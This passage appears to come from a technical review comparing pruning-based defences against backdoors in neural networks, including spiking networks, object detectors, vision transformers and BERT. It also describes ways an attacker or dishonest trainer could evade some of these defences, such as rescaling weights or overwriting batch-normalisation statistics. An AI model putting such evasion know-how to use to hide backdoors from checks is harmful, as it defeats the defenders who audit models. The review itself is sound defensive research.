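where X[τ] is the new input, V[τ − 1] is what remained after the previous step, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the leak. If the total reaches a threshold, the unit emits a spike and resets to zero. Otherwise it stays silent and carries the total forward. These networks use little power and suit event cameras, in which each pixel reports a change in brightness when it happens and there are no full frames.

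In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in such networks with a trigger that changes when events occur but not how many each pixel records. Like the label-consistent and SIG attacks in BackdoorBench, their attack is clean-label, meaning it poisons only examples of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

They trained a convolutional spiking network and a small spiking transformer on each of three datasets: N-MNIST (handwritten digits), DVS-Gesture (hand movements) and CIFAR10-DVS (an event-camera version of CIFAR-10). They trained each network with three random seeds, then pruned the last layer of spiking units before the output. In the convolutional network, this layer follows the first fully connected layer, so it is not the layer that Liu and colleagues pruned. It has 2,048 units for N-MNIST and 512 for the other two datasets. The transformer's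 layer has 128 units.

A spiking unit has no continuous activation to average, so the score of unit k is its firing rate on clean recordings:

r_k = (1 / NT) × Σ S_k(n, τ).

Here S_k(n, τ) is 1 if the unit spikes at step τ of recording n and 0 if it doesn't, N is the number of recordings, and T is 16 time steps. The program removed the units with the lowest rates first, about 1% of the layer at a time, and stopped when clean accuracy fell by four points. To make sure a removed unit was silent, it zeroed the unit's incoming weights, bias and connections to the output.

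The table gives the results in percentage points, with the standard error over three seeds. It is unclear which of three triggers the pruning figures refer to, so the third column gives the success rate of the strongest trigger before pruning.

| Dataset | Network | Strongest attack before pruning | Drop in clean accuracy | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Convolutional | 100% | 4 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
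| N-MNIST | Transformer | 100% | 4 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| DVS-Gesture | Convolutional | 84% | 5 ± 1 | 25 ± 14 |
| DVS-Gesture | Transformer | 100% | 5 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Convolutional | 100% | 4 ± 0 | 12 ± 11 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Transformer | 100% | 4 ± 0 | 28 ± 27 |

Attack success didn't change in three of the six cases. Riaño and colleagues attribute the two largest drops, 28 and 25 points, to differences between seeds. The 28-point drop is about the same size as its standard error, and the 25-point drop is less than twice its standard error. With only three runs, neither is clearly different from zero.

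Differences between seeds may still matter to a defender. When a quantity is zero in two of three runs, its average equals its standard error. The figure of 28 ± 27 is therefore what we would expect if pruning cut attack success by about 80 points in one network and hardly at all in the other two. The 12 ± 11 figure fits the same pattern, with a drop of about 35 points in one network. Pruning may have worked on some of these networks and failed on others trained the same way, as it did for Xu and colleagues when they pruned 20% of the channels.

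Riaño and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that a clean-label attacker changes only the data, not the weights. The network therefore has to learn the trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean samples. On their account, the backdoor has no channels of its own and creates no dormant units.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the paper doesn't compare the activity of these units on clean and triggered recordings. The first part of the argument also applies to *BadNets*, where the attackers changed only data, yet the sign recogniser developed units that responded only to the trigger. If clean-label attacks are different, this is more likely because the poisoned recordings really belong to the target class, so the network can learn the trigger as another feature of that class.

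Averaging over time can't explain the failure either, even though the trigger consists entirely of timing. A unit that fired only when the trigger was present would have a firing rate near zero on clean recordings, so pruning would remove it early.

Some of the attacks were also easy to notice without any defence because they lowered clean accuracy. On DVS-Gesture, the transformer had 93% clean accuracy without poisoning and between 67% and 70% with it. On CIFAR10-DVS, both networks lost at least five points. A customer whose contract set a minimum accuracy might have rejected several of the poisoned networks. The N-MNIST networks stayed within about two points of their accuracy without poisoning, and pruning had no effect on attack success in them.

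Riaño and colleagues state that they left out the fine-tuning stage. They expect it would only have restored clean accuracy, since it trains on clean data. In Zhu's results for the two clean-label attacks in BackdoorBench, fine-tuning after pruning removed most of the SIG backdoor but left most of the label-consistent one.

### Object detectors

An object detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and classifies it. The 2018 sign recogniser was an object detector, and pruning removed a good part of its backdoor, but Liu and colleagues measured only whether it classified signs correctly. An attacker could also make a detector miss an object entirely.

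Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tested misclassification and disappearance attacks on FCOS and YOLOv5, which are convolutional detectors, and on DINO, which has a transformer as its detection head. In a misclassification attack, the detector assigns an object with the trigger to the class the attacker chose. In a disappearance attack, it no longer reports the object as its true class.

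They report three measures. The first is the ratio of the detector's mean average precision on clean images after the defence to its value before. Mean average precision is a standard measure of detection quality that reflects both missed objects and false detections. The second is attack success. The third is the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their correct class. It has the same purpose as robust accuracy in BackdoorBench.

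In one experiment, Dunnett and colleagues raised the share of pruned units from 10% to 90%. The success rate of misclassification attacks fell below half only above 60% pruning for DINO, 70% for FCOS and 50% for YOLOv5. By then, detection quality on clean images had dropped severely. The true detection rate did not rise, so the detectors were not giving the right answer in place of the attacker's. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that attack success fell because the detectors collapsed, not because pruning had removed the backdoor.

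Against disappearance attacks, attack success rose steadily as pruning increased. This follows from how they define success. For these attacks

attack success rate = 1 − true detection rate,

so a detector that finds nothing has an attack success rate of 100%. The same damage that makes pruning look effective against misclassification makes it look harmful here. The rise doesn't mean that the backdoor became stronger, only that the pruned detector missed more and more objects for any reason. For someone relying on the detector to see a stop sign, the distinction makes little difference.

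These results contradict the assumption that clean accuracy doesn't need the channels the backdoor uses, or at least the assumption that pruning removes the backdoor's channels before the ones clean accuracy needs. We can't tell which from these results, for the same reason as with the image classifiers. The method may also be poorly suited to some of these detectors, since Dunnett and colleagues note that most pruning defences rely on the channel structure of convolutional classifiers and don't transfer well to transformer-based detectors. But pruning also failed on the two convolutional detectors.

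### Whether fine-tuning handles shared channels

Liu and colleagues already knew from their pruning-aware attack that a backdoor can share channels with ordinary images, and they added fine-tuning to deal with it. A defender of fine-pruning could therefore argue that the limits of pruning alone are not an objection to the combined method.

Clean images do produce gradients in shared channels, but tiny ones may not be enough to overwrite the backdoor. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the score of class c is

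∂L/∂z_c = p_c − y_c,

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network is 99% sure of the right answer, the gradient for the correct class is −0.01. If it is 50% sure, the gradient is −0.5, fifty times as large. A backdoored network that already classifies clean images confidently therefore gives fine-tuning very little to correct, even in channels that those images activate.

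Pruning enlarges these gradients by making the network worse on clean images. This fits the suggestion that pruning helped in Zhu's tests by disrupting the network in general. If so, a pruning curve in which the backdoor survives does not reliably predict how well the full method would work.

The papers on LIRA, Marksman and the spiking networks give no results with fine-tuning, so they don't show whether fine-tuning after pruning would remove those backdoors. Liu and colleagues tested that combination on their own pruning-aware networks, where it removed the face and speech backdoors but left the sign backdoor with a 36.6% success rate. In the newer object-detector study, Dunnett and colleagues ran pruning and fine-tuning separately and together. They gave the defender about 5% of the training data, which was 500 images for Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, and 100 for MTSD, a dataset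 of traffic signs.

The table shows the medians over the detectors, attacks and five random choices of clean data. The true detection rate covers only the misclassification attacks.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean detection quality kept | True detection rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Pruning | 72.1% | 3.1% | 96.7% |
| Pascal VOC | Fine-tuning | 98.1% | 9.8% | 94.5% |
| Pascal VOC | Pruning and fine-tuning | 97.2% | 9.2% | 94.7% |
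| MTSD | Pruning | 101.8% | 13.2% | 87.0% |
| MTSD | Fine-tuning | 105.3% | 35.9% | 72.2% |
| MTSD | Pruning and fine-tuning | 106.6% | 34.8% | 74.7% |

Fine-tuning helped somewhat on the traffic signs and hardly at all on Pascal VOC. Pruning before fine-tuning made no useful difference on either. After both steps, clean detection on the traffic signs was slightly better than before the defence, as with the 2018 sign network, but the backdoor still worked about three times out of four.

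The Pascal VOC result also counts against the idea that disrupting a network and then repairing it is generally enough to remove a backdoor. Pruning reduced these detectors' detection quality by more than a quarter, and retraining brought it back to nearly its original level. The retraining must have had a lot to correct, yet the median attack success after both steps was still 94.7%.

The experiment may have made fine-tuning look weaker than it is, for two reasons. The clean sets were small, with only 100 images for the traffic signs. Dunnett and colleagues also kept the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, fixed in their own method. If they did the same when testing ordinary fine-tuning, it could not change the early layers that supply the trigger detector with its input, and changing those layers is one way fine-tuning can disable a backdoor.

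The method that Dunnett and colleagues propose slightly alters the pixels of one object in a clean image until the detector misclassifies or misses it, then trains the detector to recognise the altered object correctly. With the same amount of clean data, the best version reduced median attack success to 16.3% on Pascal VOC and 3.7% on the traffic signs, and raised the true detection rate to 67.6% and 86.1% respectively. The clean images themselves were therefore not the main obstacle. However, this version lowered clean detection quality by about 10% on both datasets, far more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

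## Other ways of choosing what to prune

Fine-pruning misses a backdoor whose channels are also active on clean images, because it prunes those channels last. Later methods also zero parts of the network, but they rank the parts differently, and many prune every layer. This section first covers methods from 2020 to 2024, whose results are no longer current, and then work from 2025.

### The largest activation instead of the average

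The closest relative of fine-pruning comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*. They also prune the last convolutional layer, but they score a channel by the largest value in its activation maps, not the average:

s_k = max a_k(n, p),

where the maximum runs over all inputs n and positions p. They remove the channels with the highest peaks first, the opposite end of the ranking from fine-pruning, and don't fine-tune afterwards.

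A small trigger affects only a few positions in a map, so it can raise the peak a lot and the average only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel produces this map for a clean image:

```
1 1 0 1
0 2 1 1
1 1 2 1
1 0 1 2
```

Suppose a channel's activation map for a clean image has an average of 1.0 and a maximum of 2. Adding a trigger in the bottom right corner raises the value there from 2 to 10. The average rises only to 1.5, which a different clean image might easily produce, but the maximum is five times as high. In a backdoored traffic-sign network, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the trigger changed the maximum more than it changed two measures that sum over the whole map.

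But this channel peaks at 10 only on triggered images; on clean images it peaks at 2, which doesn't distinguish it from other channels. The researchers reconstructed likely triggers by searching for small patterns that make the network assign images to a given class, but they don't make clear which images they used to measure the peaks for pruning. If they used clean images, the rule also removes channels that respond strongly to ordinary features.

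In their network, an AlexNet trained on German traffic signs, pruning with a threshold of 7 lowered attack success from 81.6% to 48.4% and clean accuracy from 96.9% to 95.2%. A threshold of 6 lowered attack success to 43.0% and clean accuracy to 91.4%. The paper doesn't compare the method with fine-pruning, but Zheng, Tang and colleagues retested both in 2022 in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and attack success second, in percent.

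| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 93.9 / 100.0 | 92.2 / 3.0 | 92.1 / 100.0 |
| BadNets, each class sent to the next | 94.6 / 93.9 | 91.8 / 66.8 | 93.7 / 6.7 |
| Label-consistent | 95.0 / 98.8 | 92.6 / 99.4 | 92.8 / 98.8 |
| WaNet | 94.1 / 99.7 | 92.1 / 1.0 | 93.5 / 99.7 |
| Refool (a faint reflection) | 94.2 / 98.4 | 92.4 / 76.0 | 91.2 / 98.5 |
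| Input-aware | 93.9 / 97.9 | 87.0 / 16.1 | 88.4 / 88.5 |

Pruning by the largest activation removed only one of the six backdoors, but fine-pruning mostly left that one in place. The table omits the Blended attack because its published fine-pruning entry looks like a misprint.

### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

Adversarial neuron pruning instead uses a network's sensitivity to small changes in its neurons. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiplied each neuron's weights and biases by factors close to 1, chosen to increase the error on clean images as much as possible. Backdoored networks then made more mistakes than a clean one, and most of these mistakes put images in the attacker's class, although no image contained the trigger. This is probably because a small change is enough to make a dormant backdoor channel active on ordinary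 images.

The method learns a number m_k between 0 and 1 for every channel in every layer, by minimising

α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b).

Here L is the loss on clean images, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies each channel's weights by that channel's number. The maximum is over the perturbations δ and ξ, each between −ε and ε. The left-hand term keeps the pruned network accurate, and the right-hand term favours masks under which the perturbations do little harm. A channel's score is its final m_k. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, and zeroed the weights of channels scoring below 0.2. They did no fine-tuning and needed only 500 clean images.

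Without the perturbation (α = 1), no mask value came near zero, and pruning enough channels to stop the backdoor also removed some that the network needed. But a more thorough search for damaging perturbations can weaken the defense. Against the Blended attack, using ten search steps instead of one raised the remaining attack success from 0.5% to 31.3%. Wu and Wang think this happened because the extra steps made too many channels look suspicious.

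### Scores from weights and batch normalisation

Channel Lipschitz pruning needs no images at all. A trigger is a small change to the input with a large effect, so Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, looked for channels that can react strongly to small changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

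for all inputs x and x′. It is hard to compute for a channel deep in a network, so they use an upper bound, which multiplies the most that each earlier layer can stretch its input by the most that the channel's own filter can. Channels in the same layer share the earlier factors, so only the filter matters for the ranking:

s_k = max ‖W_k z‖ ÷ ‖z‖,

where W_k holds the filter's weights as a matrix, including the batch-normalisation scale, and the maximum runs over all nonzero z. The method zeroes every channel whose score is more than u standard deviations above the average for its layer, with u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet.

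An attacker who knew this rule could probably evade it. In a plain ReLU network, the attacker could halve a channel's weights and bias and double the next layer's weights on that channel. This would halve the channel's score without changing any of the network's outputs.

The same group's other 2022 paper, on pre-activation distributions, has two more scores. One exploits the averages that batch normalisation stores during training. If some training images carried the trigger, the stored mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃ of a backdoor channel reflect a mixture of clean and triggered images. The defender measures μ and σ on clean images alone and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

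s_k = log(σ̃ ÷ σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) ÷ 2σ̃² − ½.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and the trigger shifts the mean to 5. At a 10% poisoning rate, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 3.25, so the score is about 0.28. At 1%, the score is only about 0.012, so it gives much weaker evidence of a backdoor when few images are poisoned. Zheng and colleagues used 500 clean images on CIFAR-10, but found that ten were enough against BadNets, Blended and the label-consistent attack.

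A dishonest trainer can also hide this evidence easily. The trainer can replace the stored mean and variance with values from clean images and adjust γ and β so that the layer computes exactly what it did before.

The other score needs the poisoned training set, though the defender doesn't have to know which images are poisoned. For each image, the defender takes the channel's largest value before the ReLU, then rescales these values to mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their entropy,

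h_k = −∫ p_k(v) log p_k(v) dv,

where p_k is the distribution of the rescaled values. For a given variance, a bell curve has the highest possible entropy. A channel with one hump for clean images and another for triggered ones has less, so the method prunes channels with unusually low entropy. A customer who outsourced the training, as in the 2018 scenario, would not have the poisoned images and couldn't use it.

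The table gives average results from the papers that introduced these methods, all for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning used 500 clean images in each case. The last two rows leave out Blended because of the apparent misprint.

| New method | Data it needs | No defence | Fine-pruning | New method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 500 clean images | 94.0 / 97.6 | 92.0 / 21.3 | 92.5 / 1.2 |
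| Channel Lipschitz pruning | None | 94.0 / 98.7 | 90.8 / 39.3 | 93.4 / 2.8 |
| Entropy pruning | Poisoned training set | 94.3 / 98.1 | 91.3 / 43.7 | 93.9 / 2.5 |
| Batch-normalisation pruning | 500 clean images | 94.3 / 98.1 | 91.3 / 43.7 | 93.8 / 3.3 |

Each new method beats fine-pruning on both measures, but the fine-pruning results used for comparison are unreliable. Both 2022 papers test fine-pruning on a Tiny ImageNet network with the Input-aware backdoor, starting from the same 61.4% clean accuracy and 98.3% attack success. Fine-pruning cut attack success to 0.2% with 1,000 clean images in the data-free paper, but left it at 98.5% with 5,000 clean images in the other. More clean data should have helped, if anything, so the difference probably comes from the settings.

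### Change under unlearning

Two further methods begin by making the network forget its ordinary task. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, train it to increase its loss on a few clean images (500 on CIFAR-10) until its accuracy is close to chance. They then freeze these unlearned weights θ̂ and learn one mask value per filter to recover the lost accuracy on the same images:

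minimise L(m ⊙ θ̂) over m, with each m_k between 0 and 1.

The method zeroes the filters with the lowest scores, m_k, in the original network rather than the unlearned one. In one network with a BadNets backdoor, removing 41 neurons reduced attack success from 100% to 0.2%.

Li and colleagues explain this as the network reusing backdoor neurons to make up for lost features, but a simpler explanation may be enough. They observe that the unlearned network tends to put clean images in the attacker's class. The mask values start at 1 and can't go higher, so the only way to recover accuracy is to turn filters down, and the obvious ones to turn down are those that push images toward that class.

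Two-stage backdoor defence, or TSBD, uses the amount of change itself as the score. Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), add up how far each of a neuron's weights moves during unlearning:

s_k = Σ |θ̂_ki − θ_ki|,

where i runs over the weights of neuron k. They found that the neurons that change most when a network unlearns clean images also tend to change most when it unlearns triggered ones. A defender can therefore rank them without the trigger, using 5% of the training set as clean data.

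TSBD takes the top 15% of neurons and zeroes the 70% of their weights that changed most. It then fine-tunes the network with an extra penalty on large gradients. Unlike pruned channels in fine-pruning, the zeroed weights can become nonzero again.

In four CIFAR-10 networks, the zeroing lowered clean accuracy by about 10 or 11 points, to between 81% and 83%, and reduced attack success to zero. Fine-tuning then restored accuracy to about 91%, but attack success rose to between 1.4% and 2.6%. With ordinary fine-tuning instead, attack success rose to as much as 7.6%.

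Zhu's pruning of the least active channels lowered accuracy about as much as TSBD did, but left the same four backdoors (BadNets, Blended, LF and SSBA) almost intact. TSBD's result therefore depends on which weights the defender removes, and general disruption can't explain it.

Lin and colleagues also replaced average activation with their own score in fine-pruning and kept the pruned neurons off during fine-tuning. This lowered the success of most of the eight attacks and had little effect on clean accuracy. It is the most direct evidence here that average activation is a poor score, because the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

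### The newer methods under one protocol

Lin and colleagues also ran several of these defences with BackdoorBench's settings on PreAct-ResNet18. The table gives average clean accuracy and attack success over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 / 97.3 | 56.2 / 99.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.1 / 34.8 | 55.6 / 40.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 91.8 / 54.7 | 52.1 / 65.1 |
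| Adversarial neuron pruning | 91.0 / 36.5 | 52.9 / 40.2 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 89.3 / 78.0 | 56.0 / 86.0 |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 89.0 / 29.3 | 32.2 / 0.0 |
| TSBD | 91.7 / 2.2 | 53.8 / 1.0 |

Most of the newer methods did much worse here than in their own papers. Channel Lipschitz pruning left an average attack success of 78.0%, compared with 2.8% in its own paper. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because the method can score only convolutions paired with batch normalisation, and a PreAct-ResNet arranges these layers in a different order. Reconstructive pruning removed every backdoor on Tiny ImageNet but lowered accuracy by 24 points. It also lowered the accuracy of a Tiny ImageNet network that had never been poisoned.

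The fine-pruning results on CIFAR-10 match BackdoorBench's 2022 tables, which were far less favourable to fine-pruning than Zhu's. If the baseline were Zhu's average of 21.7%, fine-pruning would beat all of these pruning methods except TSBD.

On CIFAR-10, none of the newer methods kept more clean accuracy than fine-pruning. One reason is that fine-tuning can raise the accuracy of an already inaccurate network, as it did for the SIG attack, while pruning alone cannot. Another is that a defence that does little to weaken the backdoor often has little effect on accuracy. Against the Blended attack, fine-pruning hardly changed either measure, while TSBD lowered accuracy by 1.9 points and cut attack success to 2.6%.

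On Tiny ImageNet, TSBD did better than fine-pruning on both measures, losing 2.4 points of accuracy compared with 4.1. Overall, though, the best method improves on fine-pruning mainly by removing more backdoors. The accuracy advantage reported in the original papers mostly disappears when other researchers run the comparison.

### Whether the last convolutional layer is the wrong place

Fine-pruning can also be criticized for pruning the last convolutional layer, because clean accuracy depends on that layer, as Zhu's losses from pruning alone showed. Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons from across the whole network. Against Blended, it removed 233 of about 4,800 neurons in a ResNet-18 (5%) and lost only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. Wu and Wang give this wider choice of layers as one reason their method did better.

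In a plain network, however, the image information also passes through every earlier layer, so clean accuracy depends on all of them. Whether pruning a layer can remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy depends on how much spare capacity the layer has and whether the backdoor uses it. Layers in the 2018 networks had a great deal of spare capacity.

In one small test, Wu and Wang used the same pruning score on different layers of a digit classifier, which had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer before the output. Pruning two neurons in the second, and last, convolutional layer lowered attack success to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.4% and clean accuracy at 92.5%. This supports Liu and colleagues' choice to prune the last convolutional layer rather than a later layer. It doesn't settle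 whether pruning an earlier layer would be better in a deeper network.

Lin and colleagues' experiment also weakens the objection, because it changed only the score. BackdoorBench's fine-pruning prunes the last convolutional layer, and it improved with a better ranking of that same layer's channels. Most other methods changed both the score and the layers, so we can't tell from their results how much each change contributed.

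### Thresholds and knowledge of the attack

Researchers took attack success into account when choosing settings for several of these methods. Xu, Liu and colleagues picked their thresholds of 6 and 7 by comparing clean accuracy with attack success. A defender might have been able to make a similar comparison using the reconstructed trigger, whose success rate fell along with the attack's, from 74.4% to 40.9% at the threshold of 7.

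For adversarial neuron pruning, Wu and Wang suggest tuning on a known attack, such as BadNets, and using the same settings against unknown ones. Defenders can legitimately do this by planting a backdoor in a network of their own, but that requires the training that the customer in the 2018 paper wanted to avoid. The settings also don't always transfer. With ε = 0.4, the method failed to converge on MobileNet-V2, a compact network, and Wu and Wang had to halve ε. BackdoorBench's version uses more knowledge of the attack, since it picks the threshold using triggered test images, as described earlier.

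The only setting in channel Lipschitz pruning is u. Zheng and colleagues found that values between 3 and 4 generally worked on CIFAR-10. However, the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on other architectures. A defender with no data can't check whether a value works, because they can't measure even clean accuracy.

Reconstructive neuron pruning has the fairest stopping rule. Like fine-pruning, it continues until the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable. TSBD uses fixed percentages. Its figures after zeroing are the same as in a test where Lin and colleagues zeroed increasing numbers of neurons until attack success first reached almost zero, so the default percentages may reflect knowledge of these attacks. Any advantage this gave TSBD is probably small, since the final results changed little over a wide range of percentages.

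The baselines got some help as well. In the data-free paper, Zheng and colleagues adjusted fine-pruning's pruning ratio to get its best performance.

### Invertible masks

In 2025, the group behind the object-detector study returned to image classifiers. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, learn two opposite ways of pruning the same network. The mask should remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task, while the inverse mask should do the reverse. Each channel has two learned numbers between 0 and 1, a and s:

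mask = h(a) + s × h(1 − a)

inverse mask = h(1 − a) + s × h(a).

The function h rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 around an input of one half. When s is near 0, one mask keeps the channel and the other removes it. When s is near 1, both keep it, so the two pruned networks can share most of their channels.

The defender first finds channels that matter for clean images and assigns them to the mask. The defender then alters clean images so that the full network misclassifies them and the inverse-masked network, which lacks those channels, gives the same wrong answer. These alterations therefore tend to exploit the backdoor and can stand in for the unknown trigger. Finally, the defender adjusts both masks until the pruned network classifies the altered images correctly.

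Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. The table gives the median share of the original clean accuracy lost and the median attack success remaining, both in percent. A loss of 6.5% would take a network from 90% accuracy to about 84%.

| Clean images per class | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Reconstructive neuron pruning | Invertible masks |
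|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 / 29.5 | 0.0 / 51.4 | 0.0 / 71.1 | 17.3 / 5.6 |
| 10 | 6.2 / 6.0 | 0.0 / 25.2 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 9.8 / 4.7 |
| 100 | 0.4 / 12.4 | 0.0 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 6.5 / 4.2 |

Invertible masks removed more of the backdoor than fine-pruning but reduced accuracy more in every row. Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss over other pruning methods marginal, which is hard to reconcile with 17.3% against 3.2%. The masks also restored more correct answers on triggered images than fine-pruning. But with 100 clean images per class, Zhu's modified fine-tuning was better on every measure, with no median loss of accuracy and 3.3% attack success.

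Fine-pruning also had lower median attack success than all five other pruning methods in the comparison, whatever the amount of clean data, even though those methods were meant to replace it. Most of them only prune, so much of fine-pruning's advantage may come from fine-tuning. Adversarial neuron pruning reduced accuracy less than fine-pruning but was also less effective at removing backdoors, which had been its main advantage in 2021.

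### Pruning vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers, which its blocks update in turn. Each position in the list, called an embedding dimension, is roughly comparable to a channel because it holds the same kind of feature for every patch. Dunnett and colleagues adapted their masks to zero selected embedding dimensions in each block.

They tried this on a ViT-B/16 trained on German traffic signs. Median attack success was at most 6.9% for BadNets and 0.1% for BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in the image. Accuracy fell by at most 4%. But attack success stayed between 67% and 73% for the Input-aware attack, and even 100 clean images per class didn't help. The researchers call these results preliminary and give no figures for fine-pruning on the transformer.

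On a ViT-B/16 transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues used TSBD to lower the Input-aware backdoor's success rate from 92.3% to 4.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.1%. Adversarial neuron pruning left attack success at 50.7%. Against WaNet, TSBD lowered attack success from 81.0% to 1.6% and clean accuracy by 0.7 points, while adversarial neuron pruning and channel Lipschitz pruning, both designed around convolutional networks, changed neither measure.

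### Pruning attention heads in a language model

Pruning a language model can mean removing attention heads. Each transformer layer has several heads, and each head gathers information from other words in its own way. Removing a head discards its contribution for every word. The fully connected parts of the layers remain, so pruning heads can't directly remove a trigger detector from those parts.

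*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tested six ways of choosing which attention heads to prune in BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. The model's task, SST-2, was to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One attack used an unusual sentence structure as its trigger, and the other used a style resembling the Bible or poetry.

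One of the six methods scores head h in layer l by how strongly the loss depends on its key weights, which help to determine what the head attends to:

I_h = Σ ‖∂L/∂W_h‖,

summed over batches of clean sentences. The defender removes the heads with the lowest scores until validation accuracy falls below 85%, restores the last ones if necessary, and fine-tunes the pruned model. This is close to fine-pruning with a different score and different parts. Two other methods choose heads by reinforcement learning, which tries out sequences of removals, and by Bayesian pruning, which removes the heads whose behaviour is least uncertain.

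The table gives clean accuracy and the label flip rate, which is the share of negative sentences that the model labels positive under attack. The baseline is fine-tuning, because the study didn't include the original fine-pruning.

| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 91.9 / 41.7 | 92.3 / 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 91.5 / 33.4 | 91.3 / 28.2 |
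| Pruning by gradient | 91.6 / 31.7 | 91.3 / 30.3 |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 92.7 / 35.5 | 92.8 / 28.1 |
| Bayesian pruning | 92.6 / 37.4 | 92.6 / 29.5 |

The best pruning rule lowered label flips by 10 points for the sentence-structure trigger and by 7 for the style trigger. A higher learning rate without pruning came within 1.6 and 0.1 points of those reductions, well within the spread between runs. However, reinforcement learning kept 1.5 points more accuracy against the style trigger.

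The best rule depended on the trigger, so a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't have chosen the best rule in advance. Chapagain and colleagues took the 85% limit from earlier work, but they justify it with a plot of label flips at several limits, which a defender couldn't make either.

Even a model with no backdoor would misread some sentences after a program rewrote them in an odd structure or a biblical style. Without that model's error rate on the rewritten sentences, it's impossible to tell how much of the remaining flip rate of 28% to 32% comes from the backdoor.
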